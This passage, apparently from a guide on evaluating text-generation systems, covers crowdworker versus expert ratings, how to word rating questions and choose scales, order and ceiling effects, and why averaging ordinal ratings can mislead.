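For this reason, a small human evaluation can be less reliable than a metric. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore identified the better of two translation systems about as often as 600 human judgments per system did. In their analysis, human scores are right on average but vary a lot, while a metric has a consistent bias but varies little. With few judgments, the variation causes more error than the bias. The result did not extend to summarisation, where even the best metrics picked the wrong system in about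 30% of pairs, compared with about 7% for the human evaluation. Wei and Jia also define the right answer as the average human score, so their method can't reveal mistakes that most crowdworkers share.

In their datasheet, Shimorina and Belz ask researchers to report the statistical power of their sample and link to the script that calculated it. Mei and colleagues' survey found that few do. One exception is *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which presents a metric for checking whether two legal sentences mean the same thing. With judgments from five experts, the study had a power of 0.33 for comparing its two best metrics, so it was more likely to miss a real difference than to find it.

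### Crowdworkers or experts

Experts usually cost more per hour, so hiring them means collecting fewer judgments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better their judgments are.

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tested this with 200 short stories by Reddit users and 200 generated by GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. Evaluators scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The GPT-2 stories were grammatical but soon drifted off topic, so in a sound evaluation they should have scored well below the Reddit stories on everything except grammar.

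The researchers ran the same crowdwork task on the human stories on three weekdays, starting at the same time each day. The average relevance score was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Another group of crowdworkers gave GPT-2's stories 3.44. A team running the study on either of the first two days would have concluded that people write more relevant stories than GPT-2, while on the third day it would have found no difference. The day of the week may not be the cause, because each run had different workers and the scores could depend on who took the job.

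The English teachers had no trouble telling the two sets apart, even though they rated them a week apart and did not know that a computer had written the second:

| Average score | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crowdworkers, separate groups | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
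| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

In the middle row, crowdworkers who rated a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side also scored GPT-2 clearly lower. The same three teachers rated all 400 stories, whereas in the first row different crowdworkers rated the human and GPT-2 stories. Part of the teachers' advantage may therefore come from having seen both kinds of story rather than from expertise. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale, and most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

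Many crowdworkers didn't read properly. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story of up to 150 words and its four questions. Mechanical Turk's timer overstates the time they spend, because workers can open several tasks at once and leave them running. One worker with a recorded average of six minutes actually took 22 seconds. Stricter entry requirements hardly helped, because employers on the platform rarely reject work, so nearly everyone has a high approval rate.

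The teachers were not very consistent either. Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's. When two teachers met to rescore the stories they had disagreed about most, one departed from their own earlier score in about 20% of cases. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. Better instructions could have settled some disputes about rules, such as whether slang counts as bad grammar. The study therefore supports using teachers to rank two quite different systems, but gives less reason to trust their score for any one story.

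The teachers' price was surprisingly close to the crowdworkers'. Three ratings of each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with teachers the researchers knew, and $262.50 with teachers from the freelance site Upwork, who produced similar results. If a team throws out 42% of the crowdworkers' ratings as too hasty, each remaining rating costs about 41 cents, compared with 31 cents for the teachers the researchers knew and 44 cents for those from Upwork.

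Other teachers have since confirmed the basic finding. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), three teachers rated the two kinds of story in random order and clearly preferred the human-written ones on everything except grammar. The same paper reports paying teachers $35 to rate 100 news titles.

The choice between crowdworkers and experts also depends on the criterion. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, crowdworkers tend to judge a text by its form more than its content. They have particular difficulty judging whether a summary is useful or repetitive. GPT-2's stories were bad enough for crowdworkers to notice once they had something to compare them with. Current models write fluently, and their remaining faults are more often in the content, so results from GPT-2 probably understate the need for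 experts today.

A team that uses crowdworkers can improve its chances of getting reliable ratings by having the same people judge human-written texts and the output of every system. Karpinska and colleagues also recommend practice items, a language test, a limit on how many items one person can rate, and measuring the time between submissions instead of relying on the platform's timer.

### Evaluators who use AI

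Since 2022, crowdworkers have also been able to use a chatbot to do the task. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed such answers. In an earlier study cited in the paper, 34% of participants on the crowdwork platform Prolific admitted using a language model to answer open-ended questions.

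These counts include suspected cases. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work, each of which 28 of the 44 researchers mentioned. But people who don't use AI can also work fast or write in that style. Only nine of the researchers had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. No method reliably separates human answers from AI-assisted ones, so a researcher who rejects suspicious answers will sometimes refuse to pay an honest worker. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had themselves used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

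Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or questions that test attention, but AI answers still turned up. This doesn't prove the precautions useless, because the figures leave out researchers whose precautions kept out AI answers entirely.

The survey covers written answers, but a score from 1 to 5 has no writing style that could reveal LLM use. If an evaluator pastes two summaries into a chatbot and copies its choice, the team has paid for a human judgment but received an LLM's. Evaluators are probably less tempted to do this with a two-sentence summary, where clicking is quicker than pasting, than with a long report. Supervised sessions or evaluators the team knows are safer, but they cost more.

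Some teams give evaluators AI suggestions, hoping to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggested label before choosing their own. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their answers towards the model's. When the researchers scored language models against these answers, a model's F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56 higher on some labels than when they used answers from unaided people. The tasks involved subjective labelling rather than judging generated text, but the same risk arises wherever a model helps to produce the answers used to grade it.

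### What a study can't easily cover

Long texts are the most obvious problem. At 250 words a minute, an evaluator needs 400 minutes to read a 100,000-word book before judging a summary of it. At $15 an hour, that is $100 per reader, so three readers for each of 100 books would cost $30,000. Evaluating summaries of many documents is expensive for the same reason.

Researchers can show evaluators only part of a long text, but then the evaluators can't tell whether the new text fits the rest. *STORIUM* (2020) describes a test of systems that continue long collaborative stories. The full stories were too long for crowdworkers, so the researchers showed them only the extract that the model had received. The workers hardly agreed on anything, including fluency, and judging by their timings, most had not read even the extract. The researchers had a better experience with members of a storytelling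 website, who used the model's suggestions in their own stories and rated them for free, but few kinds of text have a community like that.

In specialist subjects, qualified evaluators are scarce. Thomson and Reiter doubt that crowdworkers could check medical texts, and advise hiring annotators for such work. Even the basketball reports required specialist knowledge, and the annotators disagreed about whether "frontcourt" means two players or three.

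For less widely spoken languages, a platform may have too few fluent readers at any price, and the team may be tempted to accept less fluent ones. Karpinska and colleagues' results suggest that this would distort the scores. Crowdworkers from countries where English is not the main language gave the human-written stories 3.45 for coherence, while workers from English-speaking countries gave them 3.92 to 4.11. The gap may partly reflect different habits in using the scale, but the two groups had equally good records on the platform, so a worker's approval rating clearly can't replace a language test.

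Rare errors are hard to find in any language. Thomson and Reiter suggest that a system whose medical reports support doctors' decisions should make fewer than one error per 1,000 reports. Even if a system made five errors per 1,000 reports, a sample of 100 would have about a 60% chance of containing none, so finding no errors in 100 reports would be weak evidence that the system meets this standard. A common rule of thumb is that if a sample of n texts has no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, annotators would have to check 3,000 reports and find no errors. At $30 per report, this would cost $90,000, and medical annotators would charge more per report.

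Finally, some properties belong to a collection of texts, not to any single text. Suppose a system begins every story with a lighthouse keeper finding a letter. An evaluator who reads one story may give it full marks for originality. If several evaluators read only a few stories each, perhaps none will notice the repetition. They may also miss that a system always makes the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, or that it copies good passages from its training data. Researchers could show each evaluator twenty stories together and ask how varied they are, but this takes much longer than rating one story and yields a single judgment. A program can measure repeated wording across thousands of texts at almost no cost, so it makes sense to use both methods to evaluate diversity.

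### How practitioners ration human evaluation

For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build or study text generation systems and surveyed 61. Of those surveyed, 89% said they always or often used some form of human evaluation. While 77% read the output themselves that often, only 34% used crowdworkers, 30% tested with users of a live system, and 25% sought out experts.

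Respondents' own reading was mostly informal, and only 38% of those who did it always or often followed a formal method. One interviewee described reading many samples and picking the system that seemed better overall. This takes only the researcher's time and is a sensible way to catch obvious failures, but the person who built a system will find it hard to judge it impartially. Even so, 71% of respondents considered such inspection reliable, compared with 56% for crowdsourcing.

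Survey respondents also named the top three constraints on their evaluations. Suitable datasets were the most common, at 59%. Half named expert annotators, 42% named the ability to release a system to real users, and 37% named the cost of crowdsourcing. Academics named crowdsourcing costs more often than others did (45% against 30%). More money for crowdworkers would therefore solve only part of the problem.

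Of the respondents who used crowdsourcing, 47% always or often did so only after getting good automatic scores. Among academics the figure was 57%. They computed a metric for many versions of a system and paid people to judge only the best. Zhou and colleagues surveyed a small group, mostly researchers working on English, whom they recruited through their own contacts and social media. The survey predates the recent fall in the share of papers with human evaluation, and a team today might use an LLM judge for the first round instead.

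Screening versions with an automatic metric first makes human evaluation much cheaper. At the prices in the earlier example, a team with 40 versions of a summariser would pay $9,000 to have them all rated, but $900 to have four rated. Screening works as long as the metric and the readers roughly agree about which versions are worst. One interviewee warned that they can give opposite results, as they did for the news summaries in Goyal and colleagues' study. Readers there preferred GPT-3, but a team that selected systems by ROUGE would have dropped it before any reader saw its summaries.

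## Writing a rating question: what a fluency score measures

Suppose the team with the two swimming pool summarisers wants a fluency score for each system. They have to decide what fluency means, word the question, choose a scale, and decide whether evaluators will rate anything else at the same time. Each decision can change the scores.

### Deciding what "fluency" means

Howcroft and colleagues tried to work out what the evaluations in their survey actually measured. Those labelled "fluency" fell into 15 groups. Seven were single criteria, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing, and eight were combinations, such as grammaticality with readability. One combination appears twice in the published list, so there may be only 14 groups. Evaluations labelled "readability" fell into ten groups, those labelled "coherence" into eight, and those labelled "clarity" into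 four.

Different names can also mean the same thing. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) points out that one chatbot paper defines "fluent" as grammatically correct and another defines "readability" that way. Howcroft and colleagues found 204 names for criteria and reduced them to 71 distinct criteria. They had no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations, so the counts of 15 and 71 are approximate.

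The definition matters because two evaluators can both be right and still give different scores. Suppose they read this sentence:

"The pool that the council that residents elected voted to close needs £2 million of repairs."

The first evaluator takes fluency to mean correct grammar. She finds no errors and gives the sentence 5 out of 5. The second takes it to mean that a text flows. He has to reread the sentence to work out who voted to close what, so he gives it a 2. Their scores will lower the study's agreement figure even though neither has made a mistake.

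Belz, who also worked on Howcroft's survey, has since proposed a standard list of criteria with two colleagues. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, define 114 criteria drawn from three surveys of 933 evaluations. They call the list QCET, and an earlier version appeared in 2024. It classifies each criterion in three ways, much as the datasheet by Shimorina and Belz does:

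- What the evaluator needs to see: the text alone, the text and its input, a model answer, or something outside the system, such as a user trying to complete a task.
- What kind of quality it is: correctness, goodness, or a feature such as formality, which is desirable in some texts and undesirable in others.
- Whether it concerns the form of the text, its content, or both.

In QCET, grammaticality means having few grammatical errors. Fluency means that the text flows and the reader never has to stop short. Readability means that it is easy to read, which common words and short, simple sentences help with. Applied to three invented texts about the pool, these definitions give different results:

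| Text | Grammaticality | Fluency | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pool that the council that residents elected voted to close needs £2 million of repairs." | High | Low | Low |
| "The pool will close. It needs repairs. They cost £2 million." | High | Low | High |
| "Councillors has voted to shut the pool because repairs would cost £2 million." | Lower | High | High |

If one system tends to write like the first text and another like the third, the definition of fluency decides which of them wins.

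The list seems to cover most of what researchers measure. Belz and colleagues examined 455 uses of a criterion in recent papers and had to add only 19 criteria. Yang and colleagues added six more, including creativity, empathy and the absence of toxic content, when they sorted the criteria in their much larger collection. QCET's formal definition of fluency is circular, because a better system is defined as one that produces "more fluent" outputs. The explanatory note about flow is the useful part, and a researcher would have to put it into the question. Belz and colleagues did not test whether evaluators given these definitions can distinguish the criteria.

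### Wording the question

When a paper's name for a criterion doesn't match the question evaluators answered, Belz and colleagues classify the criterion by the question. For example, in *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) treat naturalness as another name for fluency and ask, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" QCET lists this question under native speaker likeness. Native speakers write many clumsy sentences, so a clumsy text could deserve a high score.

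A question can also combine two criteria. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), crowdworkers rated overall quality "in terms of its grammatical correctness and fluency". An evaluator who finds a text correct but awkward has to decide how much each criterion counts, and evaluators will decide differently. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that mixed criteria, some combining as many as four. Asking a separate question about each criterion avoids the problem.

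Even a question about a single criterion can cover more than that criterion. At DUC, an annual comparison of summarisation systems, the 2006 question on grammaticality covered datelines, formatting codes and capitalisation errors as well as ungrammatical sentences. A summary in perfect English could therefore lose marks for a dateline the system had copied from the article.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) gives five descriptions of grammaticality that vary in detail. The shortest covers only whether the text is grammatical. Others include an instruction to ignore content and meaning, a list of typical errors such as wrong tenses and prepositions, or an explanation of each score. The instruction to ignore content would also be useful in a fluency question, because an evaluator who notices that summary B has the wrong month may otherwise take a point off for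 fluency.

Unlike "How fluent is this text?", the question "How awkward is this text?" also invites people to look for faults. Statements such as "This text is fluent" can skew ratings too, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. A team could instead ask, "How smoothly does this text read? Ignore whether the facts are right. A text reads smoothly if you never have to stop or go back."

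### How many questions, and how many points

NLG researchers call almost any rating from 1 to 5 a Likert scale. Strictly, a Likert scale consists of several statements about the same thing, and the evaluator's answers are added up. For fluency, the team could ask how strongly evaluators agree, from 1 to 7, with three statements:

- "The text flows well."
- "Each sentence follows easily from the one before."
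- "I had to reread parts of the text."

Agreement with the third statement means low fluency, so the researcher subtracts that answer from 8 before adding it to the other two. An evaluator who answers 6, 5 and 2 gets a total of 6 + 5 + 6 = 17 out of 21. A negative statement also offsets evaluators' tendency to agree with everything.

Van der Lee and colleagues recommend several questions per criterion because one answer is unlikely to capture something as complex as fluency. Several answers also allow finer distinctions. A single 7-point question has only seven possible results, whereas the total of five such questions can take any of 31 values, from 5 to 35. A further advantage is that the researcher can check whether the questions measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of questions k and the average correlation r between the answers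 to them. If the answers to every question vary equally:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With an average correlation of 0.5 between questions, three questions give an alpha of 0.75 and five give 0.83. A low alpha may mean that one question is about something else, such as grammar. A high alpha is less informative, because asking nearly the same question five times also produces one.

Of the 2018 papers with a human evaluation that van der Lee and colleagues reviewed, only about a third reported the number of questions per criterion, and it was usually one. One question is enough for something simple and clear, such as whether a text contains a spelling mistake. For fluency, two or three more questions add little work, because the evaluator has already read the text. Van der Lee and colleagues think asking more questions might make ratings as reliable as rankings, but note that nobody had tested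 this.

They also recommend a seven-point scale with clear labels, although five points was the most common choice in the papers they reviewed. They cite experiments published between 1956 and 2000, most of which found that scales with fewer points were less reliable and that adding points beyond seven didn't help. None of these experiments used text from modern language models, so they are better evidence against very short scales than for choosing seven points over five.

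The labels should be evenly spaced. DUC's five labels were "Very Poor", "Poor", "Barely Acceptable", "Good" and "Very Good". The step from "Barely Acceptable" to "Good" looks larger than the others, and no label fits a text that is simply acceptable. Labels that describe the reader's experience, such as "I had to reread one sentence", leave less room for interpretation than "Good".

### Labelled points or a slider

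Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, compared a slider with a labelled 7-point scale in six experiments. The slider was an unmarked line from 0 to 100, and its pointer started in the middle.

Different people used the two scales. On each scale, eight linguistics students rated 112 image descriptions for how well they read and how easily they would let someone pick out the right image, and 22 university staff rated weather forecasts for readability and clarity. Both sets of texts included human writing and the output of several systems. In two of the experiments, the same people repeated their ratings.

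The next table shows agreement between raters, measured from 0 to 1 by Kendall's W, with the result of the repeat in brackets. It also shows how many statistically significant differences were found with each scale, either between systems or between systems and human writers.

| Criterion | Agreement, 7-point | Agreement, slider | Differences, 7-point | Differences, slider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
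| Image fluency | 0.64 | 0.68 (0.73) | 14 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Image adequacy | 0.60 | 0.47 (0.60) | 8 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| Forecast readability | 0.53 (0.49) | 0.48 | 23 of 55 | 26 of 55 |
| Forecast clarity | 0.50 (0.45) | 0.49 | 24 of 55 | 25 of 55 |

The systems' average scores on the two scales were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96. Neither scale produced consistently higher agreement, and although the slider revealed slightly more differences, that could easily be chance. Belz and Kow recommend the slider partly because their raters strongly preferred it, though they give no figures. People often dislike having to choose 4 or 5 when their opinion lies in between.

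The choice of scale therefore matters much less than the definition of the criterion, and it may also matter less than who does the rating. On the 7-point scale, average fluency scores for image descriptions varied more between raters than between systems.

### Scoring against a reference text

To make ratings more consistent, Novikova and colleagues tried giving evaluators something to compare each text with. They took 100 short restaurant descriptions from each of three systems that generated them from structured data. Three crowdworkers rated each text for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality.

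The researchers compared three ways of rating. The first was a 6-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which the evaluator scores each text against a reference text with a fixed score. The reference doesn't have to be a model answer. If its score is 100, a text that seems twice as good gets 200 and one that seems half as good gets 50. The third, RankME, uses the same kind of scoring, but the evaluator scores the competing systems' texts relative to one another, which also ranks them.

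They also ran each method in two ways. In the first, workers saw the data and the text and rated all three criteria in one task. In the second, each criterion had its own task, and workers who rated naturalness did not see the data.

The table below shows agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from the texts rather than from differences between evaluators. The first number in each cell is for criteria rated together, and the second is for criteria rated separately.

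| Method | Naturalness | Quality | Informativeness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6-point scale | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.02 → 0.41 | 0.93 → 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation | −0.03 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.60 | 0.59 → 0.79 |
| RankME | 0.11 → 0.42 | 0.10 → 0.68 | 0.72 → 0.82 |

When workers rated each criterion in a separate task, RankME had the highest agreement on every criterion. The gain was largest for naturalness, on which evaluators using the 6-point scale hardly agreed at all. Agreement on informativeness was higher to begin with, probably because anyone can check whether a description mentions the price range. When workers rated the criteria together, the 6-point scale gave the most consistent ratings of informativeness.

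Novikova and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the continuous scale. That is doubtful, because Belz and Kow found that a slider alone did not reliably raise agreement. The comparison with other texts is a more likely cause. It gives strict and lenient evaluators a shared standard, so they no longer have to guess what a 4 means.

The methods with higher agreement did not always separate the systems better. RankME was the only method to put all three systems in a clear order on quality, but plain magnitude estimation was the only one to do so on informativeness. Neither method found a significant difference on naturalness, while the 6-point scale put one system below the other two.

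RankME also worked on a larger scale when the E2E NLG Challenge, the competition that had supplied the texts, used it to compare 21 systems. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowdworkers saw five randomly chosen outputs for the same data at a time and could give ties. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports 4,239 of these five-way rankings for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. A different system clearly won on each criterion. But 13 of the 21 systems shared second place on naturalness because even thousands of rankings showed no significant differences between them.

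### Rating criteria together or separately

Workers also distinguished the criteria better when they rated each one in a separate task. On the 6-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality was 0.54 when workers rated them together and −0.01 when they rated them separately. With RankME, the correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.04.

An evaluator who dislikes one thing about a text often marks it down on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Someone who knows from the article that the pool closes in March might give summary B, which says May, a low score for fluency as well as accuracy. If the article isn't on the screen, the evaluator won't notice the error, and B gets the high fluency score it deserves.

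However, the experiment both separated the tasks and hid the data. Hiding the data seems to have been important, because workers saw the data for both informativeness and quality, and separating those tasks raised the correlation between the two ratings. It rose from 0.55 to 0.74 with RankME and from 0.00 to 0.54 on the 6-point scale. When the tasks were separate, "overall quality" mostly measured whether the text contained the right information, although the question also mentioned grammar and fluency.

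Some researchers respond to correlated criteria by asking only about overall quality. This is cheaper, but it hides what is wrong with a text, so a developer can't tell which problem to fix. Even informativeness covers two separate problems, missing information and added information. When Novikova and colleagues asked workers to mark both, one system did best on the first and another on the second.

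Separate tasks take more work because someone has to read each text again for every criterion. Fluency is a good candidate for its own task because evaluators can rate it much faster without reading the article. Accuracy and completeness require the article, so it makes sense to rate them together unless the team needs to be sure that one score hasn't influenced the other.

### The order of the texts

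An average sentence looks better after a garbled one than after an elegant one. Evaluators also get tired, and they become stricter or more lenient as they learn what to expect. If everyone reads system A's summaries first, part of the difference between the systems' scores may come from the order.

Van der Lee and colleagues recommend starting with practice examples that include very good and very bad texts, so that evaluators are used to the scale before their answers count. In most studies, giving each evaluator a random order is enough to deal with the remaining order effects. With few evaluators, random orders may still favour one system by chance, and the team can balance the order deliberately. Four systems have 24 possible orders, but four of them are enough: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Across these four, every system appears once in each position and once directly after each of the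 others.

Another option is to show each evaluator text from only one system, so that no system's text can affect how another's looks. But differences between the groups of evaluators can then hide differences between systems, as Karpinska found with separate groups of crowdworkers. To compare systems, it is usually better to have every evaluator rate all of them in a balanced order.

### When nearly every text is fluent

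Modern language models often reach the top of a rating scale, which can hide differences between them. This is called a ceiling effect. Suppose evaluators give 90% of system A's texts the top score of 5 for fluency and the rest a 4, while B gets a 5 for 80% and a 4 for the rest. The averages are 4.9 and 4.8, which looks like a trivial difference even though B has twice as many imperfect texts. Evaluators may also find many of A's best texts more elegant than B's, but they can't express this because both already have a 5.

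Grammaticality ratings have a real ceiling because a text can't be more than fully correct, but the ceiling on fluency ratings comes partly from the scale. Adding a higher label, such as "as good as a skilled professional's writing", lets evaluators distinguish between texts that would otherwise share the top score, and magnitude estimation has no upper limit. Neither method will help if the systems are equally fluent.

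Researchers seem to be losing interest in fluency for this reason. Yang and colleagues found that it was still the most common criterion in human evaluations from 2020 to 2025, used in 806 papers, compared with 805 for relevance and 778 for factual truth. But its use has fallen sharply in dialogue and declined in summarisation, where researchers increasingly check for false or missing information. It isn't among the ten most common criteria for LLM judges, most of which date from 2024 and 2025. Human evaluators still rate it often in translation.

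Yang and colleagues suggest that dialogue researchers evaluate fluency less often because models now write well enough that it no longer needs checking. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and researchers may have become more interested in other qualities, such as safety. The counts are also imprecise because a language model sorted the criteria by name, without seeing how each paper defined them. A paper that measured grammar and called it "fluency" would count as measuring fluency.

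A small pilot can show whether a fluency question is still worth asking. If nearly all of 50 texts get the top score, the team will learn more by spending the money on evaluating accuracy. Van der Lee and colleagues note that, beyond a certain point, extra fluency may not help a text serve its purpose.

### What ratings do well

In Howcroft's survey, evaluators scored texts one at a time in 207 of the 478 evaluations and compared them with each other in only 72. Rating is more common partly because it is convenient. An evaluator reads one text and clicks once, and the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of systems. Rating ten systems takes ten judgments per article, while comparing every pair would take 45. For the 21 systems in the E2E challenge, comparing every pair would take 210. Researchers can compare a sample of the pairs instead, but that complicates the analysis.

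Ratings can also show how good a text is, which a comparison cannot. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons, both may still be too clumsy to publish. If most of A's ratings are "I had to reread several sentences", the team knows that A isn't ready. RankME loses some of this advantage because its scores depend on the reference text.

The level of a fluency score depends on who the evaluators are. Karpinska's groups of crowdworkers gave different scores to the same stories, so a 4.2 from one study can't be compared with a 4.0 from another, even if both papers call the criterion fluency. If every study includes human-written texts, readers can see how far each system falls short of a person under the same conditions.

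Belz and Kow provide some evidence that ratings can reflect how well a description works. In a separate experiment, people tried to identify the right image from each description. The average adequacy ratings of the six systems and two sets of human descriptions correlated strongly with how often people succeeded (0.87 to 0.93), on both the slider and the 7-point scale. Fluency ratings correlated only weakly with success (0.3 to 0.5), and with eight averages to compare, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. A team would therefore have learned little from a fluency score about whether its descriptions helped people identify the right image.

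## Analysing ratings: when an average misleads

Suppose an evaluator rates two texts from each of two systems on a scale from 1 to 5. System X gets 3 and 3, and system Y gets 2 and 5. The mean is 3.0 for X and 3.5 for Y, so Y looks better.

But the evaluator may not think of the five points as evenly spaced. Perhaps a 1 is useless to her, a 2 needs a lot of editing and a 3 is good enough to publish, while a 4 or a 5 only adds polish. If she put a value on each point, she might choose these:

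| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Value to the evaluator | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

X's texts are then worth 7 each, and Y's are worth 4 and 9, an average of 6.5. X now has the higher average, although she has not changed any of her ratings.

Ordinal data have an order but no known distance between the points. Interval data also have equal steps. In Celsius, for example, 10 and 11 degrees are as far apart as 20 and 21. A researcher who averages ratings treats them as interval data, because a rise from 2 to 3 then counts as much as a rise from 4 to 5.

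### How common the practice is

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist NLG conferences. Of these, 85 used ratings, and 68 of the 85 (80%) analysed them as interval data. Only three of the 68 justified doing so.

Later papers quote different figures from this review because it reports two groups separately. Of the 48 papers with ordinary rating scales, 37 treated the ratings as interval data, as did 31 of the 37 papers with Likert scales. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) mistakenly gives the second figure as 31 of 38.

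Amidei and colleagues classified each paper by the statistics it reported, so a paper with a t-test would count as treating ratings as interval data. Their review therefore shows what researchers calculated, but not whether they had considered the spacing of the scale points or how often a different analysis would have changed the result. Amidei and colleagues also cite evidence that tests like the t-test often work well enough on ordinal data. They ask researchers to justify using these tests, but don't propose banning them.

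Non-parametric tests, which researchers often use because they don't require normally distributed data, can also assume that the points on a rating scale are equally spaced. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers from CHI 2024, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Of 527 tests on ordinal data, 319 assumed equal spacing, and nearly half of those 319 were non-parametric. For example, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test begins by subtracting one rating from another, so it counts a drop from 5 to 3 as larger than a drop from 2 to 1.

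### From rated texts to a preferred system

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use economic theory to work out which conditions an evaluator must meet for the mean of her ratings to show which system she prefers.

They begin by treating a system as what economists call a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Here the outcomes are all the texts the system might produce. It may write a good story for one prompt and a dull one for the next, and nobody can read them all.

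A text's utility to an evaluator is how good she finds it, and her rating is an estimate of that utility. When researchers average her ratings of a system's texts, they are estimating the system's expected utility, which is the average utility of everything it might write.

It still has to follow that she prefers the system with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences work this way if they meet four conditions:

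- Completeness: given any two systems, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if Y falls between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still does after the same share of a third system's output replaces part of each.

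Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think independence often fails. Suppose systems X and Y never produce offensive text and the evaluator prefers X. If both now take a small share of their output from a third system that sometimes swears at customers, a company may find both unusable and no longer care which is better. Yet if one text in 1,000 drops from a 5 to a 1, the mean rating falls by only 0.004.

A defender of averaging could reply that the offensive text deserves a score far below 1, which the scale does not allow. A low enough score would lower the mean sharply, and the theory would still hold. Independence fails only if any amount of offensive text makes a system worthless. But evaluators have to use the scale they are given, so a team that worries about rare disasters should count them separately.

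### How rounding can reverse a result

Even an evaluator who thinks of the points as equally spaced can produce a misleading mean, because she has to round. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that she has an exact utility u(s) in mind for each text s and rounds it up to the next whole point. Rounding up, written ⌈ ⌉, adds r(s) = ⌈u(s)⌉ − u(s).

Suppose that X's expected utility is higher than Y's. The mean ratings put Y first if rounding adds enough to Y to cancel X's lead:

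E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] < E[r(Y)] − E[r(X)]

Here E stands for the average over a system's texts. The following example has two texts from each system:

| | Utilities | True mean | Ratings | Mean rating | Average added by rounding |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| X | 2.0, 3.0 | 2.5 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Y | 1.1, 3.1 | 2.1 | 2, 4 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

X leads by 0.4, but rounding adds 0.9 more to Y, so Y finishes 0.5 ahead.

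Rounding adds less than one point to any text's score, so a reversal is possible only if the true means are less than a point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that such small differences are common, since a new system is often only slightly better than the last. A reversal also requires rounding to favour one system consistently. In a study of 100 varied texts per system, the utilities would usually be spread across the intervals between whole points, so rounding would add about half a point to both means and mostly cancel out. A reversal is more likely if one system's utilities cluster just above a whole point. The proof shows that reversals are possible but does not show that they are common.

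A finer scale reduces rounding error. On a slider from 0 to 100, the error is less than one point. This is one reason Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, although evaluators may still see the steps on a slider as unequal.

### When evaluators use the scale differently

Averaging scores from several people requires their numbers to mean the same thing. Suppose three evaluators score X and Y from 0 to 100. Two of them give X five points more than Y, and the third gives Y 40 points more than X. Y's average is 10 points higher, although most evaluators preferred X. That result may be right if the third evaluator sees a much bigger difference between the two. But he may just use more of the scale, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

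If every evaluator rates every system, differences in strictness don't affect the comparison between systems, because a strict evaluator lowers every system's score by the same amount. Differences in how widely evaluators spread their scores do not cancel out.

Boutilier (2003) studied the same problem in decision theory and found that decisions based on average utility across people depend on how each person's utility is represented. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain his result, the average is meaningful if people also agree on the best and worst outcomes and on the score for each.

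Translators can come close to using a rating scale in the same way, because a researcher can show them a correct translation and a badly wrong one and tell them what score each should get. A story or a chat reply has no single ideal version to put at the top of the scale. Magnitude estimation gives all evaluators the same reference text, but this fixes only one point on the scale.

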